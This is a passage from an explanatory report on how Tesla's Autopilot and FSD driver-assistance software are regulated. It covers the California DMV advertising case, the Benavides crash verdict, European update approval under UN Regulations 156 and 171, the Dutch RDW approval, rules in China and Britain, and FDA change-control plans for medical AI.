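The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies for deceptive advertising anywhere in the country. In 2018, two consumer groups asked it to investigate Tesla, but it does not appear to have brought a case.

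### California's case against "Autopilot"

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has had more effect. It licenses companies to make and sell cars in the state, and it can suspend those licences for misleading advertising. It filed accusations against Tesla in July 2022, although it dated them to November 2023 in later announcements.

The California DMV objected to two labels that Tesla had used on its website since May 2021, "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". It also objected to a description of the system as designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". According to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), cars with these features could not operate as autonomous vehicles when Tesla published the advertisements, and still could not in December 2025.

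At a hearing in June 2024, Tesla's lawyers pointed to the many notices telling drivers to supervise the system. They also argued that "capability" referred to what the cars could do after future software updates, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024). The administrative judge refused to dismiss the case before the DMV had presented its evidence. Tesla also argued that the DMV had known about the two names since 2014 and 2016, as Electrek (2026) reported, and that the state was violating the company's right to free speech.

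The best of these arguments is that Tesla warns drivers. They have to enable Autosteer on the touchscreen before they can use it, and each time they turn it on, a message tells them to keep their hands on the wheel. The manual adds several pages of limitations. Nobody who read all of this could reasonably conclude that the car drives itself. But many people never read the manual, while they see the name before they buy the car and use it every time they talk about it.

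The argument about future updates is weaker. "Capability" normally means something a product can do now, and buyers could have understood it Tesla's way only if they knew that the software did not yet exist. The DMV's long silence might make a heavy penalty unfair, but it does not affect whether the words were misleading.

The free speech defence depends largely on whether the advertising was misleading, which the DMV had to decide anyway. US courts protect advertising only if it is not actually or inherently misleading. If an advertisement is only capable of misleading people, a state will usually have to accept a clarification instead of banning the words. Tesla would therefore want a court to see "Autopilot" as an ambiguous word whose meaning Tesla's warnings had made clear.

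After a five-day hearing in July 2025, the judge took the opposite view, concluding that Tesla had deliberately used ambiguous names to mislead buyers, which the judge called part of "a long but unlawful tradition". The proposed penalty was to suspend both Tesla's manufacturing licence and its dealer licence for 30 days. On 16 December 2025 the DMV adopted the findings but reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" or have its dealer licence suspended.

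In a post quoted by Hot Air (2025), Tesla replied that "not one single customer came forward to say there's a problem". This is poor evidence that the name was harmless, because a driver who overestimates Autopilot but never has a close call has no reason to complain. Some Tesla customers had also been suing the company since 2022 over its claims about self-driving, although their case centred on FSD.

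Tesla complied within the 60 days. According to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), the company stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and avoided suspension. Tesla could keep the name "Full Self-Driving" because it had already added "(Supervised)". This result is odd, since "Autopilot" has an innocent reading, as airline pilots supervise their autopilots too, whereas "full self-driving" without the qualifier describes a car that needs no driver.

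The state DMV's order changed what Tesla sold beyond that state. Carscoops reported that the company discontinued Autopilot altogether in the United States and Canada. But the DMV had acted against Tesla's marketing, and its action did not cover what appears on the car's screen. Within about two months of the DMV's announcement, Tesla released the version of FSD that replaced "Autopilot" on the screen with "Self-Driving".

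Tesla has also sued to overturn the ruling. The lawsuit is dated 13 February 2026, four days before the DMV cleared the company. Tesla argues that the agency never proved that consumers were confused, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*. *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser* (Konnath, 2026) reports that Tesla wants a Los Angeles court to vacate the order. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

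If Tesla wins, California can still use a second law. Since 2023 the state has barred manufacturers from naming or describing a partial automation feature in a way that would make a reasonable person think the car is autonomous. Under a rule like that, a regulator would not need to find customers who had been misled.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A federal jury in Miami heard the most detailed evidence so far on how marketing might contribute to a crash. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot along Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour there, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. He then dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died,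 and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

Their lawyers could cite a video, released by Tesla before McGee bought the car, stating that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". Parts of the video were staged, and a Tesla crashed during the filming. They could also cite a 2017 talk in which Musk predicted that owners would be able to sleep in their moving cars in about two years.

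The lawyers had no evidence that McGee had seen the video or knew of Musk's statements, and McGee did not think Musk had influenced the purchase. He said his ideas about Autopilot came from information about the car and probably from online videos, including one of Tesla drivers with their hands off the wheel. Mary Cummings, an expert witness for the plaintiffs, blamed the crash on McGee's complacency and confusion about Autopilot, but conceded she had no empirical data showing that the name confused users.

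McGee's testimony about his own beliefs is more revealing than the video. He knew that Autopilot did not make the car self-driving and that stopping at a stop sign was his job. But he also thought that if there was a parked car ahead, his car "would stop and not hit it". Drivers can accept full responsibility for a car while overestimating its ability to brake on its own. Tesla's warnings mostly address responsibility, so McGee could have agreed with nearly all of them and still reached for the phone.

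Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claim that Tesla had negligently misrepresented Autopilot, so the jury did not decide whether the marketing had deceived McGee. The jury considered whether Autopilot's design was defective and whether Tesla had failed to warn of its dangers. According to WSHB, a law firm that defends companies, Tesla's public statements mattered at trial mainly as a possible basis for punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating victims.

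In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

Tesla (2025) asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. It argued that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash, that McGee had overridden the cruise control with his foot, and that he had not read or followed clear warnings. It also argued that Musk's statements concerned future technology and had prejudiced the jury. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), the court called the plaintiffs' use of those statements "misleading" and "manipulative" because their lawyers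 had taken some of them out of context.

The punitive damages may be the most vulnerable part of the award. Tesla argues that Florida law caps them at three times the compensation it owes, or about $128 million. It also points out that in 2025 a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages in another Autopilot case, on a record Tesla considers almost identical.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) and a coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed briefs supporting Tesla. The coalition objects to a duty to install safety features that are not standard in the industry. The appeal was still pending in August, and the court does not appear to have decided it since.

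Even if the verdict stands, it will not establish that the name "Autopilot" caused the crash. The jury may have held Tesla partly responsible because Autopilot operated on a road it was not designed for, or because the car did too little to keep McGee attentive.

### What the lawsuit uncovered

The lawsuit revealed much more about one crash than NHTSA's reporting system normally does. In US civil cases, each side can demand documents, data and sworn testimony from the other through a process called discovery. The crash happened two years before NHTSA issued its crash-reporting order, but a report under the order would not have contained most of what the lawyers found, because companies do not have to describe how the driver had used the system in the months before a crash.

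That history was the most damaging evidence in this case. In the three months McGee had owned the car, he had 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot shuts itself off for the rest of a trip because the driver has ignored its warnings. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and resumed using Autopilot. On the day of the crash, he had had one strikeout and was one warning away from another. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

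Tesla had a log of McGee misusing the system, whereas a survey can show only that some drivers will probably do so. Cummings thought that Tesla would probably have suspended McGee from Autopilot that day under the rules it introduced in the 2023 recall. If so, a suspension would have been more likely to prevent this crash than a more modest name, although McGee might still have reached for the phone in an ordinary car.

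According to the car's data, its computer had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. It did not warn McGee about any of them or apply the emergency brakes. It gave only one late alert, 1.65 seconds before impact, when Autopilot shut itself off.

Tesla did not hand over some of the crash data, so the plaintiffs had to hire a forensic expert to recover it. When shown the evidence, Tesla said it had made a mistake and had not thought the data was there, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. The plaintiffs called this a cover-up, while Tesla points out that Bloom found no bad faith and no harm to the plaintiffs' case. Even by Tesla's account, it failed to find its own records of a fatal crash until outsiders proved they existed. NHTSA's audit of late crash reports concerns a similar problem.

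A Tesla engineer also testified that the company kept no records of Autopilot-related crashes until March 2018, according to a summary by Particle News. Tesla gave NHTSA some airbag data before then, so the engineer may have meant that nobody was systematically tracking Autopilot's role in crashes. Musk had claimed in October 2016 that Teslas on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers. If the summary is accurate, he made that statistical claim before the company was tracking Autopilot crashes.

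Lawsuits are a slow way to get this information. The trial came more than six years after the crash and concerned software Tesla had long since replaced. Most cases also end before reaching a jury. Fortune (2025) noted that suits over Tesla crashes are often dismissed or settled.

In March 2025 a California judge ruled that a jury could decide whether Musk's statements had led another Tesla driver to believe that Autopilot could drive the car by itself. The driver's car had hit a pickup truck in 2019 and killed 15-year-old Jovani Maldonado. This account comes from Singleton's *Tesla Faces Fraudulent Misrepresentation and Punitive Damages for First Time*, published by a law firm that also represented the Benavides plaintiffs. Tesla settled the Maldonado case that September, shortly before the trial, so no jury decided the question about marketing.

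### The same name on different software

The name of an ordinary safety feature describes roughly the same thing for the life of the car. Tesla has sold "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) since 2016, and in that time the name has referred to a promised feature, a test version for volunteers, a system built around hand-written rules, and an end-to-end neural network. An owner who learned one year that FSD was bad at left turns may find the next year that it handles them well but has become worse at something else.

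The name arguably becomes more accurate as the software improves, but it does not necessarily become safer. Take an invented example in which an early version makes a dangerous mistake every 100 miles. Drivers expect trouble and fail to correct only one mistake in 1,000, so they crash once every 100,000 miles. A later version makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles, but drivers relax and miss one in 50, so they crash once every 50,000 miles. The crash rate has doubled even though the software makes a tenth as many dangerous mistakes. Believing that a car is "almost self-driving" can therefore be dangerous for a driver even when it is true.

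Advertising can also outlast the version it describes, or apply to only some cars. The owner of a 2018 Tesla can learn little about that car from a video of the latest FSD on the newest computer, though both systems are called FSD. A regulator could require any claim about what FSD can do to include the software version and hardware it applies to. Tesla could do this easily because it already records both for every car, and buyers and investigators could check the claim later.

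### Selling future updates

Tesla can improve a car after selling it, so it can charge today for features it expects to deliver later. Predictions about autonomy then become part of the sales pitch. The statements in the court and DMV records often described abilities the software was far from having.

| When | What Musk or Tesla claimed | What Tesla's software could do then |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Autonomous driving was "basically a solved problem" | Autopilot, for highways; no FSD software in customers' cars |
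| 2017 | Owners could sleep while the car drove in about two years | Much the same |
| April 2019 | Within about a year, human intervention would make driving less safe | Autopilot; the first FSD Beta was 18 months away |
| From May 2021 | The system was designed for trips needing no action from the driver | FSD Beta, for selected testers who had to supervise it |

Musk may have believed these predictions, and companies need some freedom to talk about what they are developing. But Tesla was selling FSD for thousands of dollars during these years, and a buyer who expected autonomy in a year had a much better reason to pay than one who expected it in ten. If a carmaker promised that next year's update would double a car's range and charged for it in advance, most people would treat the promise as part of the deal.

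The effect on safety is less direct. A driver who has paid for full self-driving and waited years for it may be quick to believe that the latest update delivers it. This is plausible, but researchers do not seem to have tested it.

Customers in California have sued Tesla over one of these promises, focusing on a statement on its website that every car sold from October 2016 had the hardware needed for full self-driving. In August 2025 Judge Rita Lin let thousands of buyers sue together. She wrote that Tesla does not pay for traditional advertising and reaches consumers through its website, YouTube channel, sales events and Musk's personal Twitter account, among other means, according to *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case* (2025).

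That way of advertising later helped Tesla. On 16 October 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, threw out Lin's order because the buyers could not show that they had all been exposed to the statement. The court did not decide whether the statement was false, as Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) points out. Buyers can still sue individually, but few will pay for a lawsuit against Tesla to recover the price of one software package. The buyers have asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

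The private lawsuits have had the same difficulty. In Miami, the victims' lawyers could not show that McGee had seen the video, and the California buyers could not show that everyone had read the website. The DMV did not need to show that a particular driver or buyer had seen an advertisement, which is a good reason to have a regulator police the names and advertising.

Tesla's move to subscriptions may reduce the problem for new customers. Someone who pays $99 a month can cancel if an update disappoints, so Tesla has to sell them mostly on what FSD can do now. People who bought the package outright in 2016 or 2019 paid for what Tesla predicted it would do, and many of their cars have computers that cannot run the newest versions.

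## How do other countries check updates before they reach the road?

In the European Union, a carmaker needs an authority's approval before it sells a new type of car, and must go back to the authority before making a change that affects that approval. The same rule covers over-the-air updates to driving software. Most of the detail is in two United Nations regulations, Regulation 156 on software updates and Regulation 171 on driver assistance.

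Countries negotiate these regulations at the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) in Geneva. Countries that apply a regulation accept each other's approvals under it, so a manufacturer need not repeat the tests in each one. The United States does not take part in this arrangement and relies on self-certification, although it helped chair the task force behind Regulation 156, according to slides by Zastrow (2021) of the carmaker Stellantis.

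### Regulation 156: how a company updates its cars

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) took effect in January 2021, and the EU has required it for all new cars since July 2024. Zastrow summarizes its aim as ensuring that a car's software "is and stays compliant" with the car's approval. The approval authority mostly examines the carmaker's procedures rather than its code.

The manufacturer first sets up a software update management system, a set of procedures for preparing, recording and sending updates. The manufacturer must identify each version, determine which cars can safely take it, protect it from tampering and tell owners what it changes. An authority audits the procedures and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. The car must also be able to recover from a failed update, usually by returning to its previous software.

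Next, the manufacturer gives the relevant software an identifier called an RXSWIN, which ties it to an approval under a particular regulation. In an example from UL, a testing company, the identifier for steering software approved under Regulation 79 begins with "RX79", followed by the manufacturer's own number for the software. An inspector can read the identifier from the car and check it against the approval. But the manufacturer has to change the identifier only when an update leads to an extended or new approval, so two cars with the same identifier may have different releases. A crash investigator would still need the company's version records.

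The third step determines how much the authority sees. Before every update, including those a workshop installs by cable, the manufacturer must assess whether it affects an existing approval, as the software company itemis explains. The manufacturer must check whether the update changes anything the authority relied on, adds a function the car did not have when it was approved, or affects another system needed for safe driving. It must record the answer even if it is no.

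A manufacturer can send a new colour scheme for the screen straight to customers, but it has to notify the authority and wait before releasing an update that changes how the car steers itself. The authority may decide that the existing approval still covers the car, ask for more tests, extend the approval or require a new one.

### Regulation 171: how driver assistance must behave

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets requirements for the on-road behavior of Level 2 systems, which it calls "driver control assistance systems". The United States has no such requirements.

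These requirements are not equally firm. "Shall" on its own means the system must always comply. "Shall aim to" allows for circumstances in which it cannot, and "shall be designed to" covers behaviour that an authority checks mainly by studying the design. When the car starts a manoeuvre by itself, the system "shall be designed to" follow national traffic rules. The regulation allows for the possibility that full compliance may not be achievable, and relies on the driver to comply where the system does not. A car that runs one red light therefore has not necessarily broken the terms of its approval.

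The system must check that the driver has hands on the wheel, eyes on the road, or both. If the driver ignores its warnings, the system must stop the car. The drafters expected drivers to supervise less as systems improved, and they acknowledged that monitoring can detect where drivers look but not whether they are thinking about the road.

Manufacturers must also report "safety-critical occurrences" to the authority and file periodic reports. The 2024 text defines these occurrences as collisions that happen while the system is on and either set off an airbag or injure someone who then needs medical assistance. This covers some injuries that NHTSA's crash-reporting order would miss, because that order requires hospital treatment. Unlike NHTSA's order, however, the definition does not cover collisions in which the system was switched off within the 30 seconds before impact.

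The regulation's introduction advises manufacturers not to use terms "deemed misleading by national authorities" in their marketing. This advice helps only after an authority has objected to a term.

Countries have been loosening the limits on what these systems may do. A first set of amendments took effect in 2025, after the usual six months for countries to object (United Nations, 2025). Authorities can now approve hands-off driving on motorways. A second set would allow more hands-off driving and more manoeuvres that the car starts itself. GlobalAutoRegs records that Norway's representative worried this would bring driver assistance "too close" to automated driving, but the working group sent the draft forward for a vote in June 2026. Even if countries adopted it then, it would not take effect until about the start of 2027 because of the objection period.

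A further proposal, from April 2026, would extend hands-off driving at up to 130 km/h to "highway-like" roads. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), it also deals with the repeatability of tests on software that does not follow written rules. Tests on neural networks are hard to repeat because a small difference in the light or in another car's position can change the result.

### How FSD got its first European approval

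RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved FSD (Supervised) on 10 April 2026. Regulation 171 did not allow some of what the system did, such as hands-off driving on ordinary streets. RDW therefore used the exemption for new technology in Article 39 of the EU's approval law, according to heise online's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands* (2026).

An applicant for this exemption must show that the technology is at least as safe as the existing rules require. Traficom (2026), Finland's transport agency, explained that FSD also needed exemptions because some of those rules are written for systems that handle each task with a separate function, while FSD works as a single end-to-end system.

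RDW examined FSD for more than 18 months. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes over 1,000 test runs and 3,000 hours of testing, on tracks and public roads, in busy cities and extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving, and its own experts reviewed Tesla's statistics. The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla’s FSD Supervised* (2026) reported that Tesla had to meet more than 400 requirements. No American regulator has examined any version of FSD this closely before its release.

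RDW could still learn very little about the crash rate from the driving data. At the rate Tesla reports for the United States, one airbag crash per 5.3 million miles, the test cars would have about 0.2 such crashes on average in 1.8 million kilometres. RDW compared the test cars with recent Teslas that did not have FSD. If Tesla employees drove the test cars, as they did in Finland, they were probably more attentive than ordinary owners, which would make FSD look safer than it is in normal use.

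The figures became controversial in June, when Reuters reported that Tesla had given RDW its self-published safety statistics. Ten of the eleven researchers Reuters consulted criticised them, according to *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (Gore-Langton, 2026). The Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, refused to pause or reopen the approval. RDW answered that it had relied on European data and its own tests. That is a reasonable reply to critics of Tesla's American statistics, but outsiders cannot check it. RDW says it cannot always release commercially sensitive information, and Tesla asked for the safety file to stay sealed, according to *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026).

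RDW also softened its main claim. In April it wrote that strict driver monitoring made the system "safer than other driver assistance systems", but in June it wrote "at least as safe". In between, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, had asked for evidence of the benefit. ETSC's *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) also asked whether the Dutch knew about NHTSA's investigations of FSD at red lights and in poor visibility. That question points to a weakness in checking first, because much of the evidence about how FSD fails comes from the United States, which let people use it earlier.

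RDW attached conditions to its approval. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be able to take over immediately, and the car temporarily locks them out of FSD if they are persistently inattentive. Tesla has to report to RDW every month instead of once a year. The approval covers only cars with the newest computer, and RDW warns that the European software is not comparable with the American version.

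By mid-June, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres on roads in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". RDW did not define "relevant incidents". By the 3/r rule, zero incidents over that distance is consistent with a rate as high as one per 8 million kilometres (5 million miles), close to the rate of airbag crashes that Tesla reports in America. The first two months were reassuring, but they could not show that the European version was any safer. In late November RDW said it had not had to intervene over any relevant incident since April, according to TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026).

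### Other countries changed the product

The Dutch approval was valid only in the Netherlands at first. Other EU countries could recognise it or wait for a vote by all the member states. Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark and Belgium were among the first to accept it (Shahan, 2026, *Tesla's Level 2++ Supervised Full Self-Driving Approved In Belgium*). By early November, ten countries, including the Netherlands, had approved FSD. Finland followed on 10 November (EconoTimes, 2026, *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System*).

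EU-wide approval needs the support of at least 15 countries that together have at least 65 percent of the EU's population. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) gives 15 December as a possible date for the vote. If the vote passes, the European Commission will have to adapt the general rules to the new technology, and Traficom expects that work to take about two years. Other manufacturers could then use the same rules.

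National authorities examined the Dutch decision critically. Finland's transport agency, Traficom, pointed out that a driver whose hands are off the wheel has to grab it, possibly while it is turning, before correcting a mistake. It questioned how FSD would overtake on hilly two-way roads where the cameras cannot see far ahead. It also looked at a setting that let drivers choose a maximum speed up to 50 percent above the limit, or 75 km/h on a 50 km/h street.

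Germany helped settle the argument about speed. Its transport ministry agreed with Tesla on a margin of 10 percent, then announced its support on 6 October, according to Nedelea's *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*. Tesla also offered to change the system's name. By 10 October its European websites called it "Tesla Assisted Driving", according to Nieuws.nl's *Tesla wijzigt naam rijassistent na kritiek* (2026).

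RDW approved the speed change on 3 November (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026, *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整*), the margin resets to zero each time the car starts, and the new name appears on the screen and in the manual. The site also reports that RDW concluded the update would not harm how the system worked, left the approval document unchanged, and notified the nine other countries that had recognised the approval.

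This is the best public example of how Europe handles a later version of FSD. RDW made its decision four weeks after Germany's announcement, though Tesla may have applied before or during that time. The episode also shows the value of having others review a regulator's decision. RDW had accepted the 50 percent margin and the name "FSD Supervised" in April, and both changed only after other governments and safety groups objected.

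### One red-light update under two systems

This table compares what Tesla must do in the United States and in the Netherlands if it retrains FSD to run fewer red lights.

| Stage | United States | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Tell nobody, unless NHTSA has asked about planned changes in an investigation | Assess whether the update affects the approval, and record why |
| Evidence | None required in advance | Enough for RDW to judge whether the system still meets its requirements, with more tests if RDW wants them |
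| Permission | None needed | Wait for RDW if the update affects the approval |
| If the old behaviour was a safety defect | Report to NHTSA within five working days of deciding so | Correct the danger and inform the authority |
| After release | Report serious crashes to NHTSA, without mileage | Report serious crashes, and send RDW monthly data |

The red-light update clearly affects the approval, because Regulation 171 requires the system to be designed to follow traffic rules. RDW would have to review the update before Dutch drivers received it. In the United States, Tesla could release it immediately, and NHTSA might learn of it months later from a response to an information request.

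Regulation 156 is much harder to apply when an update could have unintended effects. Suppose Tesla retrains the network to follow cyclists more smoothly. The retraining could also change how the car treats traffic lights, even though nobody intends it to. On a strict reading of the regulation, RDW should see every retrained version, because any of them might affect the approval. On a looser reading, Tesla has to submit only the versions it expects to change something relevant. The strict reading could overwhelm RDW if Tesla released European versions every ten days, as it did in America in autumn 2026. The looser reading would miss the side effects that worry regulators most.

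RDW does not appear to have published which reading it applies. Regulation 156 suits software with separate parts, where engineers can show that a change to the parking function did not affect the steering. With a single network, the manufacturer must test the new version on everything that matters to find out what else has changed.

### China

Under a notice that China's industry ministry and market regulator issued in February 2025, a carmaker must file an update with the ministry before sending it to cars. If the update changes the car's approved technical characteristics, the company must get approval first. The regulators also told companies not to use updates to hide defects, a concern NHTSA raised when it wrote to Tesla in 2021. A mandatory national standard on software updates, similar in outline to Regulation 156, has applied to newly approved models since January 2026.

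The ministry became stricter about names after a crash in March 2025 killed three people. A Xiaomi SU7 hit a barrier seconds after its driver-assistance system warned the driver of an obstacle. The following month the ministry told carmakers not to exaggerate what their systems could do, and to stop advertising them as "autonomous" or "smart" driving. Tesla first called its system "FSD Intelligent Assisted Driving" in China and then dropped "FSD". By May 2026 it was using "Tesla Assisted Driving", according to Electrek (2026), about five months before it used that name in Europe.

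Rules on how well Level 2 systems must perform will take longer. In September 2025 the ministry published a draft mandatory standard that would require these systems to detect when drivers take their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road, and to pass track and road tests. The draft would take effect in January 2027, so carmakers do not have to meet it yet.

### Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024. It lets the government reserve certain terms for vehicles it has authorised as self-driving. It also creates an offence of marketing other vehicles in a way likely to make people think the vehicles can drive themselves without supervision. A prosecutor could bring a case over an advertisement without having to show that it caused a crash, the difficulty victims' lawyers faced in Miami.

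The Act requires the government to monitor how well authorised self-driving vehicles drive and to publish reports. Regulators can demand information from the companies and suspend an authorisation. Neither the monitoring nor these powers would cover FSD (Supervised), because a driver still has to watch the road, but the Act's marketing offence would apply to it.

Most of this is not yet in force. The government plans to implement the full scheme in the second half of 2027, and the marketing offences do not appear to apply yet. For now, Britain checks driver assistance through type approval. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* covers Regulation 156, which is part of that system.

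### What checking first costs

The most obvious drawback of prior approval is delay. Tesla opened FSD Beta to every paying customer in North America in November 2022, while Dutch owners waited until April 2026. The Dutch regulator, RDW, did not cause all of that delay. It said in November 2025 that it expected Tesla to demonstrate in February 2026 that the system met the standards, and it approved the system about two months after that.

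Tesla's American data allow a rough estimate of how many more crashes a delay might lead to. In 2025, cars on FSD had about 0.2 major collisions per million miles, roughly half the rate for manual driving on the same mix of roads. If the software caused that whole difference and worked equally well in Europe, a two-month delay in the Netherlands would have led to about three more airbag crashes, the number prevented in the first two months of Dutch use. But that assumption is generous to Tesla, and the early versions that Dutch drivers missed included the FSD Beta software that Tesla recalled in 2023 for breaking traffic laws.

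Delay matters more when dangerous software is already on the road. After the false-braking update of 2021, waiting four weeks for approval of a fix would have been absurd, but Tesla could protect drivers that weekend by going back to an older version. A European manufacturer could do the same if the authority had already approved the older version. If that version has the same fault, the wait is harder to defend, and authorities would need a faster way to approve the fix.

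Some owners also go without features. Traficom counted about 6,500 cars in Finland that could use FSD, and said Tesla had not applied for approval for older cars. Owners elsewhere in Europe who bought FSD years ago also lack it if their cars have an older computer. This may be as much Tesla's commercial choice as the regulator's decision, but having to prove each hardware version safe gives Tesla less reason to support old hardware.

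A less visible weakness of both systems is that they trust the manufacturer to make the first judgment. In America the company decides whether the old software had a defect, and in Europe it decides whether the new software affects an approval. The European question is better because the company has to answer it before release and keep a record that auditors can inspect. If Tesla classified a retrained network as irrelevant to steering, for example, an auditor could challenge that classification. But RDW issues about 50,000 approvals a year for vehicles and components, so it cannot investigate every claim as thoroughly as it did the original FSD application.

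Approval also fails if a company deceives the authority. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed European tests for years because their software detected the test and reduced emissions during it. The same software got the cars through American emissions certification, which regulators grant before sale. Researchers exposed this by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. A regulator that approves software in advance still needs to test it after release.

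### Is either system safer?

No published study appears to have compared the safety of the same driving software under American and European rules. Tesla uses different versions in the two places, Europeans have had FSD for only a few months, and only the newest cars there can use it. Americans die on the roads at more than twice the European rate per person, but they also drive farther, and the gap existed long before driver-assistance software.

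The different approval dates within Europe could help researchers measure how FSD affects crashes. They could compare recent Teslas in the Netherlands, where owners got FSD in April, with the same models in Finland, where owners got it in November. If FSD halves airbag crashes, researchers would need about 120 million miles with it and 120 million without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. At their early pace, Dutch owners alone would take about 16 months to drive 120 million miles on FSD.

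Even a clear result on whether FSD prevents crashes would not show whether checking updates in advance does. To learn that, researchers would need to know how many updates Tesla submitted to RDW, how many RDW sent back and why, and how often an approved version later needed correcting. RDW could publish those numbers without revealing how the software works. NHTSA would then need comparable figures for American releases, including how many faults Tesla corrected without a recall.

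## Could a regulator approve a plan for changes instead of each version?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets some medical device makers update their AI software without asking permission each time. When a manufacturer applies to sell a device, it can include a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make and the tests each must pass. If FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This approach differs from that of European car regulators, who review relevant updates one by one before release, and from that of NHTSA, which usually steps in after something has gone wrong.

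FDA has stricter rules than NHTSA. AI devices generally need its authorisation before sale, and so do later changes that could significantly affect their safety or effectiveness. A company that wants to retrain its software on better data may therefore have to apply again first. *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI, notes that companies generally lock the software once a regulator has authorised it. But locked software can become less accurate as patients and clinical practice change.

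### The three parts of a plan

Congress created the legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A change that would normally need a new application does not need one if it is consistent with an authorised plan. FDA (2024) explained in guidance what a plan for AI software should contain, and reissued the guidance in August 2025 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*. A plan has three parts:

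- a description of modifications, which lists each planned change, the reason for it and how often updates will come
- a modification protocol, which sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release it, with pass marks fixed in advance
- an impact assessment, which weighs the risks and benefits of each change alone and of all of them together

One of FDA's hypothetical examples is software that monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when one becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to raise fewer false alarms. Under the plan, the new version must achieve this while keeping its sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, within a "non-inferiority margin" of the original's. If the original detects 95 percent of emergencies and the margin is two points, the company must show with statistical confidence that the new version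 detects more than 93 percent. Measuring 93.5 percent in a small sample would not be enough, because the true figure could easily be below 93.

If the retrained software can also predict instability before it begins, the company would need a new application before it could claim that ability, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. In another of FDA's examples, a program that analyses skin lesions can move to new phones if their cameras meet the plan's specifications, but not to a heat-sensing camera that was not included in the plan. No plan can change a device's intended use. If a version fails its tests because of the change itself, the company must record the failure and drop the change.

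If a company breaks its plan, FDA generally considers the device "adulterated and misbranded" and can go to court to seize it or stop its sale. By contrast, Tesla's promise to "improve" FSD Beta in the 2023 recall had no threshold for judging whether Tesla had kept it.

FDA also wants companies to compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version, because small losses could otherwise add up. If a carmaker released a version every ten days, and each could have a crash rate 2 percent higher than the last and still pass, the crash rate could double in a year.

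### An update that went through the process

The program Fibresolve helps doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring lung disease, from chest scans. Its maker, IMVARIA, produced a second version under an authorised plan. The new version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and runs the old software if the lung measurement is missing. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on the same 300 patients. Some of the researchers work for IMVARIA.

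Of the 83 patients who had the disease, the old version detected 34 and the new one detected 37. The 95 percent confidence interval for the change in sensitivity ran from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 9.1. The plan's margin was a fall of 10 points, so the new version passed easily. Testing both versions on the same people made the comparison much more precise, since the two gave different results for only ten of the 300.

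The margin was generous, however, because the old version found 41 percent of cases and, with enough patients, a new version that found only 32 percent could have passed. IMVARIA had also used the same 300 patients to validate the first version. Reusing them makes the comparison fair, but a company that tests many versions on the same patients can gradually learn what passes. In its guidance, FDA asks companies how they will prevent this.

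### Few devices have plans, and little is known about the results

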